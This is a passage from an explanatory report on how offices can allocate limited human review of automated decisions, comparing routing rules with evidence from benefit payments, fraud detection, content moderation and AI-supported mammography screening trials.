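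Both findings can be true, because the members of a class with a high error rate can still differ in how likely they are to be wrong. Suppose a model marks 100 answers as doubtful and 400 as sure, and a score splits each class into a riskier half and a safer half. The last two columns give the number of wrong answers in two invented cases.

| Group | Answers | Wrong in case A | Wrong in case B |
|---|---|---|---|
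| Doubtful, riskier half | 50 | 35 (70%) | 22 (44%) |
| Doubtful, safer half | 50 | 25 (50%) | 8 (16%) |
| Sure, riskier half | 200 | 40 (20%) | 40 (20%) |
| Sure, safer half | 200 | 20 (10%) | 20 (10%) |

In case A, even the safer doubtful answers are wrong more often than any group of sure ones, so an office with 100 reviews should check the whole doubtful class, which corrects 60 errors. The score makes no difference at that budget. With only 50 reviews, using the score to pick the riskier half of the class corrects 35 errors, compared with an average of 30 when choosing at random within the class.

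In case B, the classes overlap in risk. Checking all 100 doubtful answers corrects 30 errors, while checking the riskier half of them and 50 of the riskier sure answers corrects 32. An office that counts all errors equally should send a whole class first only if even the safest items in it are more likely to be wrong than the riskiest items outside it.

If errors differ in harm, the office should compare expected harm instead. Suppose an error on a doubtful answer in case B does twice as much harm as an error on a sure one. The safer half of the doubtful answers then has an expected harm of 0.32 per answer, compared with 0.20 for the riskier half of the sure ones, so experts should again review the whole doubtful class first.

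Another weakness of the single cut-off in *READY or Not* is that the same stated confidence can mean different success rates in different classes. An office could correct this by measuring how often answers at each confidence level are right in each class, then ranking all items by those rates. Rare classes make this hard. Only 27 of the 750 cases had "medically ambiguous" as the correct answer, too few for reliable estimates at several confidence levels. It may be safer to treat such a small class as a single group.

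The FOLIO and MALLS result doesn't by itself support direct routing, because its classes reflect a model's uncertainty rather than the harm an error would do. Reviewing items flagged as high-risk first will catch errors at a similar rate only if those items are also unusually likely to be wrong, and many high-risk decisions are routine. *READY or Not* is more useful to an office that has already adopted direct routing. If more items are flagged than the budget covers, the office can use a score to choose which ones to review instead of taking them in order of arrival. The confidence scores in that study separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the score in case A, so the gain may be modest.

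### A review queue that shrinks

The share of items that needs ordinary review can also change over time. Tian, Chen and Queiroz (2026), in *HIRA*, describe a system that sorts a bank's trade-finance documents into 80 categories, many of them nearly identical. The system started with 648 labelled examples and works as follows:

1. It compares each new document with the labelled ones and accepts the leading category if the match is strong enough.
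2. Otherwise, a language model inside the bank's own network checks the document against the most similar examples.
3. If that model is not confident, or chooses a category that none of those examples has, the document goes to a human.
4. The system adds the human's answer to its examples, giving more weight to documents on which it had been wrong or unsure. It also records which categories it confuses, so that later prompts can mention the words that tell them apart.

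The share of documents sent to humans fell from about 18.8% to 6.2% without any retraining. Over the whole stream of 30,233 documents, humans corrected 1,945, or 6.4%. That is barely above the final rate, so most of the fall must have come early, unless the rate dipped below 6.2% at some point. The corrections took one reviewer about six working days.

Tian and colleagues checked whether the queue was shorter only because the system had become overconfident. They measured the accuracy of the system's own answers on 1,714 separate documents, without counting any human corrections. Accuracy rose from 88.0% before the first correction to 92.7% after 1,000, and the other 945 corrections did not raise it further.

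Rare categories gained little. For the 38 rarest, the F1 score went from 0.695 to 0.701, after falling as low as 0.667. For the 25 categories of medium frequency, it rose from 0.836 to 0.904. The average over all 80 categories reportedly rose from 0.792 to 0.855, but the scores for the separate groups imply a final average of only about 0.823. Whichever figure is right, an office whose most harmful errors fall in rare categories could shrink its queue and improve its overall accuracy without becoming much safer.

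This system also shows how a score can turn into a class. When asked for a numeric confidence, small language models tended to repeat 0.950, the acceptance threshold they could see. Tian and colleagues replaced the number with a five-step scale, which produced more varied answers. In separate tests on a public set of documents, the language model's acceptance threshold largely determined how much work reached humans. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 increased the share of documents that humans corrected from 13% to 25% and the final F1 score from 0.907 to 0.942. Sending more documents to the language model hardly changed the human workload.

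Direct routing would not shrink in the same way, because an item remains high-risk even as the system improves. Suppose the benefits office uses 80 of its 100 daily checks on high-risk claims, and 188 of its 1,000 claims are ordinary but doubtful. The other 20 checks would cover 11% of those 188 claims. If their number fell to 62, the same 20 checks would cover 32%.

But the queue can't shrink until the office has collected corrections, which takes five times as long with 20 checks a day for doubtful claims as with 100. Starvation can therefore last longer than you would expect from the flag count alone, unless the corrections on high-risk claims also teach the system about ordinary ones.

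### The missing head-to-head test

None of the four studies' main experiments compares direct routing with residual review at the same budget or reports misses on high-risk items. Wayfair's results come closest to giving a reversal miss rate. If a wrong answer means a wrong verdict on whether the image is eligible, nearly every error is a reversal. The router would have made about 425 errors without review, and 241 remained after humans checked 21.7% of the images, a miss rate of 57%. The data do not show which errors would do the most harm, so there is no matching figure for a rule that sends harmful cases first.

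A direct test would need items with known answers and a harm label that someone assigned before seeing which decisions were wrong. It would also need many more items than most of these experiments used. At the rate in the earlier benefits example, 12 high-risk errors per 1,000 claims, a test set the size of Wayfair's would contain about 17 high-risk errors. A measured miss rate of 50% would then have a margin of error of about 24 percentage points. Reducing that to 10 points would take about 100 high-risk errors, or roughly 8,000 items.

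## Simulations on benefit, fraud and moderation records

Operational records can supply the thousands of cases such a test would need. A researcher applies several review rules to the same cases and compares the errors that remain. Records rarely show what a reviewer would have done with an unreviewed case, so the researcher has to assume how long reviews take and how often they succeed.

### Payment errors in food assistance

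SNAP is the US programme that helps low-income households buy food. The federal government has historically paid for the benefits, but from October 2027 a state must pay part of the cost if its payment error rate is 6% or more. The rate is overpayments plus underpayments as a share of benefits issued. The state's share starts at 5% of benefit spending, which can be hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

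A state can lower its payment error rate by having experienced staff check cases before it pays benefits. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* simulates such checks for 48 states and the District of Columbia. It uses federal quality-control records, for which auditors reinvestigated a random sample of households and noted the size, location and cause of each error. It trains a risk model on the 2022 and 2023 records and simulates reviews on the 2024 records. Before the simulated reviews, 27 jurisdictions had error rates of 6% or higher.

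Reviewers in the simulation have two aids:

- The risk model estimates the chance that a case contains an error. Reviewers then check chosen parts of the case, such as earned income. Each part takes 10 minutes, and a check has a 50% chance of correcting every error in it.
- An AI tool flags specific discrepancies. It flags 80% of the errors that are visible in the file, and 80% of its flags are real. A flag takes five minutes to check, and the reviewer corrects 80% of the real ones. The tool cannot see income from a job that the applicant never mentioned.

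Under the main procedure, reviewers check every flag, starting with the riskiest cases, and then do ordinary reviews of the cases without flags. Under the alternative, they take cases in order of risk throughout, checking the flags in each case and doing ordinary reviews of the chosen parts that have none.

| Procedure | Jurisdictions brought below 6% |
|---|---|
| AI flags only | 19 |
| Risk model only | 25 |
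| Flags first, then unflagged cases | 26 |
| Case risk throughout, using flags | 27 |

The alternative reaches one more jurisdiction but typically costs more in the others. The paper gives no overall figure for that difference. Its headline ratio of seven to one is the median cost of review by the risk model alone compared with flags first.

The assumptions explain why reviewing flags first takes less reviewer time. In an hour, a reviewer can check 12 flags and correct an average of 7.7 errors. The same hour allows six ordinary checks, which would correct only three errors even if every part checked had one. If one part in five had an error, the average would be 0.6. A reviewer who follows case risk throughout makes these slower checks while flags on other cases are still waiting.

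The extra jurisdiction is the District of Columbia, which has to remove about 57% of its error dollars. Flags first removes at most 55%, because reviewers check only the flags on a flagged case and never search the rest of it. The alternative includes that search, so it can remove more error dollars, but it uses more of the review budget because it does the search early. An office could probably combine the advantages of both methods by checking all the flags first and then searching the rest of every case, flagged or not. The study did not simulate this order.

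Flags first is also sensitive to reviewer mistakes because it bans second searches. The procedure brings only 24 jurisdictions below the threshold if reviewers correct 60% of the real flags instead of 80%, and 25 if the tool notices 60% of the visible errors instead of 80%. An ordinary review may still catch an error in a case without flags, but reviewers can't search a flagged case again.

A better ranking of cases would not remove the gap in cost. Even when the simulation gave reviewers a score that showed exactly which cases contained errors, review without flags cost a median of three times as much as flags-first review, because reviewers still had to find the error within each case. A tool that locates errors may therefore help residual review more than a more accurate score would.

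The size of this difference is uncertain because the simulation generated the flags from errors that auditors had already found, rather than using a real AI tool. The assumed time for an ordinary check may also be too long. The paper cites one state's case study in which experienced workers checked two kinds of income in under five minutes per case. The cost ratio falls in proportion to the assumed time, from 14 with 20-minute checks to 3.5 with five-minute checks. At two and a half minutes per part, it would be below two.

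Both procedures are forms of residual review, since they flag cases by how likely an error is, regardless of the harm it would do. The study therefore cannot show what would be lost under direct routing. It also cannot measure most reversals. The data omit families the state wrongly refused, because auditors sampled only households that were receiving benefits, and families it should have refused, because the public file leaves out households the auditors found ineligible. The error rate also treats a dollar underpaid the same as a dollar overpaid, although an underpaid family may go short of food.

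### Fraud cases and the capacity of each analyst

Public data on human fraud reviews are scarce, so researchers often simulate the analysts as well. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) provides a dataset of one million bank account applications, with the decisions of 50 synthetic analysts. Software generated the applications from anonymised real ones. The analysts vary in accuracy, the details they look at and how far they follow the fraud model's score.

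FiFAR defines capacity separately for each batch of cases, such as those that arrive in one working day. A table H lists how many cases each analyst can take from each batch, so H(b, j) = 20 means that analyst j can take 20 cases from batch b. The researcher can vary the share of a batch that humans may review, the spread of capacity among analysts, the share of analysts who are absent and the kinds of analyst on the team. If humans may review 20% of a batch of 250 cases, they can review 50, or one each when all 50 analysts are present with equal capacity.

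The simplest rule in the tests works as follows:

1. The model ranks the batch by fraud score.
2. The system declines the top 5% automatically.
3. It sends the next cases to analysts at random until their capacity runs out.
4. It accepts the rest.

A missed fraud counts as much as about 19 wrongly declined applicants. By this measure, the model alone had a loss of 918. In one set of tests, reviewing 20% of cases lowered the loss to 753, and reviewing 50% lowered it only to 746. The 7-point difference is well within the variation between runs. The additional cases had lower fraud scores, so there was less fraud to find, and analysts can mistakenly decline honest applicants. When all the analysts relied heavily on the model's score, reviewing more cases could increase the loss. With one assignment method, it rose from 873 at 20% to 900 at 50%.

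Assigning cases at random makes no use of analysts' individual strengths. The 2024 method by Alves and colleagues, introduced in the discussion of learning to defer, estimates how likely the classifier and each analyst are to be right on every case. It can learn the analysts' chances from past decisions even if only one analyst decided each case. Training gives more weight to costlier errors. A solver then assigns each case in the batch to the classifier or one analyst, making the sum of these chances as high as possible without exceeding any analyst's workload limit.

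An invented example shows why the solver assigns the whole batch together. Ana and Ben can each take one case. Ana has a 95% chance of being right on case 1 and 90% on case 2, while Ben's chances are 90% and 60%. A system that takes the cases in order gives case 1 to Ana and leaves case 2 for Ben, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. Giving case 1 to Ben and case 2 to Ana raises this to 1.80.

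Alves and colleagues tested the method on fraud alerts divided between a classifier and teams of nine synthetic analysts. The alert model flagged either 5% or 15% of honest applications. The table gives the average cost per 100 alerts when a missed fraud costs 1 and a wrongly declined applicant costs 0.057.

| Who decides the alerts | 5% alert setting | 15% alert setting |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (decline every alert) | 4.79 | 5.27 |
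| Classifier alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Team and classifier, at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Best available by separate analyst models | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Whole-batch assignment | 3.40 | 3.19 |

The reported saving averaged 8.4% over six combinations of alert setting and error cost. In five combinations, whole-batch assignment was significantly better than the method with separate analyst models. The comparison was inconclusive in the sixth, where the cost of wrongly declining an applicant was very low and the system ranked the analysts' chances of being right no better than chance. An office that cannot predict which analyst will do well on a case has little to gain from this kind of assignment.

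The test is more about who should review an alert than which cases deserve review, because humans had to review about nine-tenths of the alerts. Cases without an alert could not be reviewed. In FiFAR, the fraud model caught 57.9% of fraud when it flagged 5% of honest applications, so a team that saw only those alerts would miss at least 42% of the fraud, however well the system assigned them.

### Daily and monthly budgets

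Both fraud papers warn that balancing work over a month differs from balancing it every day. Suppose the benefits office can check 100 claims a day, and 160 expensive claims arrive on Monday and 40 on Tuesday. Of these claims, 20% are wrong, compared with 2% of automatic-pass claims. If the office could pool its 200 checks over the two days, perfect reviewers could check every expensive claim and correct 40 errors. With a daily limit, they would check 100 expensive claims on Monday and 40 on Tuesday, then use Tuesday's other 60 checks on automatic-pass claims, correcting about 29 errors in total.

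A simulation that pools the month's reviews therefore counts corrections that the office cannot make, unless Monday's claims can wait or the experts can work longer on busy days.

In FiFAR's own results, batch size hardly mattered. Moving from batches of 250 to batches of 5,000 raised the loss in some comparisons and lowered it in others, always by less than 3%. But every batch within a test had the same number of cases, and reviewers could take the same share of each, so no day was busier than another and only the mix of cases varied. If cases fall into batches at random and reviewers take 20%, about 5% of reviews in batches of 250 go to different cases than they would if all the cases were ranked together. In batches of 5,000, about 1% do. The cases that miss out rank close to the cut-off, so losing them does little damage. Real surges in fraud or claims could make a daily limit do much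 more damage.

Long planning periods are a disadvantage while the system is still learning what each agent is good at. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, varied the batch size on bank marketing records, where two models shared the task of predicting which customers would open a term deposit. Error was lowest with medium-sized batches. With small batches the system kept to the workload limits less smoothly, and large batches delayed the outcomes it learned from.

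Wu and colleagues also give a rule that needs no batches. It keeps a running account for each decision-maker and subtracts a penalty from their estimated accuracy as the account grows. If an expert should handle 10% of cases in the long run, the setting in the main experiments raises the penalty by 0.45 for every case sent to the expert and lowers it by 0.05 for every case sent elsewhere, until it reaches zero. The expert can still receive an unusually suitable case soon after the last one, but the higher penalty then makes later cases more likely to go elsewhere. This suits a monthly target, but an expert with a strict daily limit would also need a hard cap.

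### Facebook's moderation queues

*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook, now Meta, used to plan the work of thousands of content reviewers. It replays past reviewing tasks using their final labels, the time each took, the growth in views of each post and the reviewers' working hours. Managers could use it to test a new rule before changing the real queues. The published charts use simulated data and omit the values on their vertical axes, so they show the direction of an effect but seldom its size.

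Facebook measured a review by the number of bad experiences it would prevent relative to its cost. The measure could account for predicted views, the severity of the violation and review time. This resembles the ranking by prevented harm per minute in the arithmetic above, except that the stakes change while a post waits, so one that spreads quickly can become the most urgent item in the queue.

Makhijani and colleagues compared two ways of dividing reviewers among three groups of queues, A, B and C. Most of the valuable reviews were in A and C. Under strict ranking, reviewers finished A before starting B, and B before starting C. The split plan assigned 40% of reviews to B and the remaining 60% to A and C, with A first. Strict ranking prevented more harm at low capacity, but the split plan did better at higher capacity.

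In a hypothetical example of how this happens, each group contains 50 tasks, and each review prevents 10 units of harm in A, 2 in B and 6 in C.

| Reviews available | Strict ranking (A, B, C) | 60:40 split | Ranking by value (A, C, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 340 | 500 |
| 100 | 600 | 640 | 800 |
| 150 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

With 50 reviews, strict ranking uses all of them on A, while the split gives 20 to B. With 100, strict ranking completes B before starting C, while the split has already reached C. The split does better here only because the strict order puts B ahead of C, and ranking by value does at least as well as either plan. A fixed order of classes can therefore seem right when capacity is short but waste reviews once the office hires more reviewers.

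Strict ranking can also cause starvation. Makhijani and colleagues point out that a queue may get no attention if the people who can work on it can also work on a more important one.

A formula sets the order of tasks within each queue. One of the tested formulas adds a term for waiting time to the probability that a task will escalate. Giving waiting time more weight reduced missed deadlines across the queue but made the escalated tasks wait longer.

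Another formula favours a sensitive class without putting every item in it first. Facebook wanted good coverage of widely seen posts, especially those about civic matters, health or COVID. The simulator multiplied a post's predicted views by the larger of 1 and W times the probability that the post was about one of those topics. With W = 4, a post with a 50% chance of being about health counts as if it had twice as many views. In the simulation, this weight achieved at least half of the possible gain in topic coverage with only a modest fall in overall coverage. Larger weights achieved the rest of the gain but reduced overall coverage more. The result supports giving a class moderate preference rather than absolute priority, although coverage counts reviewed posts, not corrected errors.

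### Toxic comments and uncertain ones

Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues made the most direct comparison between ranking by apparent harm and ranking by doubt in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). They trained classifiers to recognise toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, then tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from about 50 news sites. The simulated moderators never made mistakes and could review between 0.1% and 20% of the comments.

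If p is the classifier's estimate that a comment is toxic, the toxicity ranking puts the comments with the highest p first. The uncertainty ranking starts with the scores nearest 0.5, as Muric and Minton's rule does. A comment with a score of 0.99 is therefore near the top of the toxicity ranking and near the bottom of the uncertainty ranking. The toxicity ranking resembles direct routing because it puts the most harmful-looking comments first, regardless of the classifier's certainty. Under this ranking, moderators reach the toxic comments that the classifier missed only after checking every comment it marked as toxic, because the missed comments have scores below its cut-off.

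Kivlichan and colleagues measured review efficiency, the share of reviewed comments on which the classifier had been wrong. Overall accuracy after review is

accuracy before review + b × review efficiency.

If a classifier is right 92% of the time and moderators find errors in 40% of the comments they check, reviewing 10% of comments raises accuracy to 96%. The uncertainty ranking was far more efficient at small budgets, with a gain of more than 30 percentage points in the authors' summary. The toxicity ranking overtook it at large budgets, and did so sooner on the news comments. The authors attribute this to the classifier's errors: its false alarms outnumbered the toxic comments it missed, so reviewing the comments it flagged eventually uncovered many errors.

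Kivlichan and colleagues conclude that the toxicity ranking reduces false alarms but may leave more abuse online, while the uncertainty ranking balances the two kinds of error more evenly. By the formula above, the more efficient ranking also gives higher accuracy, so the toxicity ranking is more accurate at large budgets. But the AUROC of the classifier and moderators together, which does not depend on a single cut-off, was higher with the uncertainty ranking at every budget tested.

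All of this assumes that the classifier's decisions take effect without human approval. If a moderator must approve each removal, reviewing an obviously toxic comment is useful even when the classifier is right. For that case, Kivlichan and colleagues suggested sending moderators a mixture of highly toxic and highly uncertain comments, but they did not test one.

Later work has dropped some of the assumptions in these two studies. Kivlichan and colleagues used a fixed classifier and no queue, whereas the moderation model by Lykouris and Weng, described with the queueing models, has a queue and a classifier that is still learning. The classifiers in the Kivlichan study were versions of BERT, a much older and smaller language model than today's, so the budget at which the rankings change places is probably out of date, but the trade-off between false alarms and misses does not depend on the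 model's age.

### Accuracy when the important class is rare

The same experiment shows why an office should not set its review budget by overall accuracy. When the basic classifier moved from Wikipedia to the news sites, its accuracy rose from 92.3% to 96.3%, but it became much worse at recognising abuse, and the AUROC of its toxicity scores fell from 0.97 to 0.78.

Accuracy rose because toxic comments were rarer on the news sites, where they made up about 2.5% of comments, compared with 9.6% on Wikipedia. A program that approved every news comment would have been right about 97.5% of the time, more often than the classifier was. A platform that reviewed as many comments as it expected its classifier to get wrong would have reviewed 7.7% on Wikipedia but only 3.7% on the news sites, even though the classifier was worse at finding toxic comments on the news sites.

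Suppose that 25 of 1,000 comments are toxic. A lenient model flags none of the comments and is 97.5% accurate. A strict model catches 20 toxic comments and wrongly flags 30 harmless ones, so it is 96.5% accurate. With 50 reviews, perfect moderators can check everything the strict model flagged, which leaves five toxic comments online. With no flags from the lenient model, they would have to check 50 comments at random, which would find about one toxic comment and leave 24 online.

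## Trials and experiments with human reviewers

Real reviewers miss some errors in the items they check, unlike the moderators in that example, who recognise every toxic comment they open. How many errors reviewers miss can depend on what else is in the queue. The best measurements come from breast-cancer screening. Radiologists read huge numbers of mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), very few of which show cancer, and later diagnoses reveal some of the cancers they missed.

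In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. Programmes can use an AI risk score to decide which mammograms need a second reading, or any reading at all. "High risk" here means likely to show cancer, whereas in the benefits office it means that a wrong decision would be harmful. If nobody read a mammogram, the programme would pass it as normal, so the chance of cancer is the chance that the automatic decision is wrong. Sorting mammograms by that score is therefore a form of residual review. None of the screening studies tests direct routing, but they show how people behave when software has sorted their queue.

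### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the usual double reading or to reading with AI support. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure in the AI group:

1. The software gives each mammogram a score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of mammograms get each score.
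2. One radiologist reads the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9. Two read those with a score of 10, and the second can see the first one's assessment.
3. The radiologists know the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they read the images once without help and then again with marks on the suspicious areas.
4. The software flags roughly the top 1%. Radiologists recall these women for further tests unless the alarm is obviously false.

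Among the first 80,000 women, the AI group needed 46,345 readings and the control group 83,231, a reduction of 44.3%. Radiologists found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI support for doctors, gives detection rates for the whole trial of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a statistically significant difference.

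| Score in the AI group | Mammograms | Readers | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72.3 |

The first and second readings of the top class made up only 12% of the group's readings but covered 85% of the cancers found. The lowest class accounted for two-thirds of the readings.

The allocation rule only removed second readings, so it can't explain the extra cancers by itself. The radiologists must have read differently, whether because of the marks, the scores, or closer attention to a short list of likely cancers. MASAI tested the rule, marks and scores together, so it can't separate these causes. It also took place at a single reading centre with mostly experienced radiologists.

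The closest measure of missed cancers is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a margin of error from 0.65 to 1.18. This met the trial's requirement of at most 20% more interval cancers, but doesn't establish whether AI support reduced them.

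Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was clearly higher with AI (80.5% against 73.8%), but this probably overstates the fall in missed cancers. The published rates, combined with the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, imply about 75 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers found apparently would not have surfaced before the next screening. Some would probably have been found at that screening, and others might never have done any harm, but all of them raise sensitivity.

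Not every interval cancer is a reading mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers. They found visible signs in 37 cases and none in the other 82, where a second reader could hardly have helped.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the software version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening found, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version gave that score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers and 44.5% of interval cancers. More than half of the interval cancers would therefore fall outside the double-read class under either version. A flagger's improvement on the errors that reviewers already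 catch may be a poor guide to its performance on the ones they miss.

### PRAIM and the unread stream

The German PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each could choose case by case whether to use the AI. The AI tagged the least suspicious 57% of mammograms as normal. If a radiologist cleared a mammogram that the AI rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert marked the area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

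Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and they recalled slightly fewer women with AI. These figures are adjusted, and the raw detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Many radiologists had read the normal-tagged mammograms in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, so the control group contained more of the likely cancers. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving most weight to readers and kinds of mammogram well represented in both groups. This protects less well against bias than MASAI's random assignment. Some of the authors work for Vara, which makes the software.

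PRAIM is more useful for comparing the yield of each kind of review. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts, accepted 1,077 and found 204 cancers as a result, one for every 11 alerts. Finding out how many cancers were among the rejected alerts would require follow-up. The 154,891 normal-tagged mammograms in the AI group yielded 20 cancers and 1,905 recalls. At the average of 39 seconds a reading, reading each of them twice would take about 3,400 hours, or 170 hours per cancer. Eisemann and colleagues recalculated the results as if nobody had read these mammograms. Detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% in the main analysis, and recalls fell to 15% below the control group's level.

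Dembrower, Wåhlin and colleagues (2020) simulated a no-reader stream on past Swedish mammograms. Leaving the lowest-scoring 60% unread would have missed none of the cancers that screening found. Leaving 70% unread would have missed 0.3% of them, and leaving 80% unread would have missed 2.6%. MASAI's figures fit these results well, although its software may differ. In MASAI, scores of 1 to 7 covered 76% of mammograms and 2.5% of the cancers found.

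The simulation also had an extra-assessment stream, which would give a more sensitive test to women whose mammograms radiologists had cleared but the software still rated as suspicious. This is a very pure form of residual review. Of 547 cancers that doctors diagnosed later, between screenings or at the next round, 72 were in the top 1% of scores and 174 in the top 5%, so each of the next four percentage points added about 26 on average. These are upper limits, because the simulation couldn't show whether the better test would have found the cancers. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a randomised trial that has since offered a stream of this kind to women with a clear mammogram and a score in the top 6.9%. The trial assigned half of the participants to an MRI scan.

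### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested it in a working hospital. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, so slowly that only about 1% of all cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the 50 cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

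The two settings differed in more than prevalence, although one might expect radiologists to try harder when they believe the patients are real. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, saw a similar rise. They gave radiologists 758 old screening mammograms, half from women with cancer, without telling them the proportion. The radiologists found 81% of the cancers and raised false alarms on 33% of the healthy women, compared with 61% and 2% in the original screening.

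A reader can find more cancers by telling them apart from normal tissue more accurately, or just by reporting more of the doubtful cases. Signal detection theory measures the first ability as

d′ = z(share of targets found) − z(share of false alarms),

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0. The published rates give these values:

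| Readers | Cancers found | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans, clinic, about 1% cancer | 70% | 20% | 1.4 |
| Evans, laboratory, 50% cancer | 88% | 27% | 1.8 |
| Al-Bazzaz, original screening | 61% | 2% | 2.4 |
| Al-Bazzaz, 50% cancer, no AI | 81% | 33% | 1.3 |
| Al-Bazzaz, 50% cancer, with AI | 75% | 14% | 1.8 |

The two studies disagree about whether higher prevalence makes readers more discerning. Readers in the second study lacked the patients' earlier images and biopsy history, which may explain their low d′. In both studies, readers were more willing to report a cancer when prevalence was higher. This helps a lot in a queue full of errors but very little elsewhere. If the second group's rates applied to 1,000 mammograms with ten cancers, the more willing readers would find two more cancers and raise about 300 more false alarms. An office would therefore gain little by telling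 its experts to be more suspicious of everything.

Concentrating the likely errors is a better way to use the prevalence effect. Lång and colleagues designed the MASAI trial partly for this reason. They expected radiologists to miss fewer cancers when they knew a mammogram came from the high-risk list, and to raise fewer false alarms when reading the low-risk list. About one in 14 mammograms on the high-risk list led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in 164 across the AI group. But cancers become even rarer on the low-risk list, so readers may be more likely to overlook them there.

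This favours residual review, which fills the queue with likely errors, over direct routing. Suppose 100 checks would cover 20 errors under residual review and five under direct routing. With perfect reviewers, direct routing is better if a high-risk error is more than four times as harmful as an ordinary one. If reviewers catch 88% of errors under residual review and 70% under direct routing, the rates in the Evans experiment, they correct 17.6 and 3.5 errors, and the break-even ratio rises to about five. The real increase would probably be smaller, because error rates of 20% and 5% are much closer together than the 50% and 1% in that experiment. Experts may also look harder when they know that a mistake would be serious, which none of these experiments tested.

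### Long queues and time pressure

Flagging more items lowers the share of true positives among them. If MASAI had double-read every mammogram with a score of 8 or more, the high-risk list would have been over three times as long, and only about one mammogram in 39 on it would have led to a cancer diagnosis, judging by the cancers found. Even if the radiologists had time for the extra readings, some of the benefit of concentrating on high-risk mammograms would be lost.

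If the queue grew but the reviewers' time did not, each item would get less attention, as in Bartolucci and Vivo's model of selective checking. Suppose reviewers have 100 claims with 20 errors and catch 88% of them, or 17.6. The office then adds 50 claims with two errors to the same working day. If the reviewers' catch rate falls by more than eight percentage points, to below 80% of the 22 errors, they will correct fewer errors than before.

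There is little direct evidence on the size of such a drop, because reviewers had no deadline in any of these studies. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, review laboratory work in which people searched for rare targets, such as weapons in X-rays of luggage. Forcing them to search for longer did not reduce misses in a difficult search. This doesn't show that an office can safely shorten its reviews, because accuracy may fall much more when reviewers are stopped early than it rises when they get extra time after finishing.

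People also decide for themselves how long to look. When Chen and Howe had participants search for a faint letter T, they took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that there was no target when targets were common, compared with 13.5 seconds when targets were rare. PRAIM's radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on mammograms with a safety-net alert and 16 seconds on those tagged normal. An office that concentrates errors in its review queue should therefore expect each review to take longer. Managers who base daily quotas on review times from an ordinary queue may create time pressure.

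### Reliance on the automated answer

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had their radiologists read the 758 mammograms again six weeks later, this time with the AI's output on screen. Accuracy over all the cases improved, as the higher d′ in the table suggests, but the radiologists found 23 fewer cancers: they missed 39 that they had found before and found 16 that they had missed. Counting each reader separately, they withdrew 168 findings, 57 of them in women who had cancer, and added six.

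The AI's threshold came from ordinary screening, where cancer is rare and it makes sense to be cautious about raising alarms. Half the women in this list had cancer, and the threshold pushed the radiologists back towards the caution they use in ordinary screening. An office that selects likely errors for review but shows reviewers a verdict calibrated for the whole queue could lose some of the benefit in the same way. To avoid this, it could recalibrate the verdict for the reviewed items or hide it until the reviewer has decided.

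PRAIM's safety net is a way of reviewing the likeliest errors. It alerts radiologists to a suspicious mammogram only after they have cleared it, so it cannot lead them to dismiss a finding. The normal tag, however, appears before they start reading. Among mammograms with that tag, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 0.23 in the control group. Reliance on the tag could explain this difference, but so could the way radiologists chose their cases, and the rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers.

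Reliance on AI may also weaken reviewers' own skills. Sánchez cites a before-and-after study of colonoscopies performed without AI. Doctors found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of these examinations before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. A single study of that design can't rule out other causes. If the effect is real, an office that measured its experts' accuracy before introducing an AI assistant would be relying on an outdated figure.

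### Paying for effort, and planting errors

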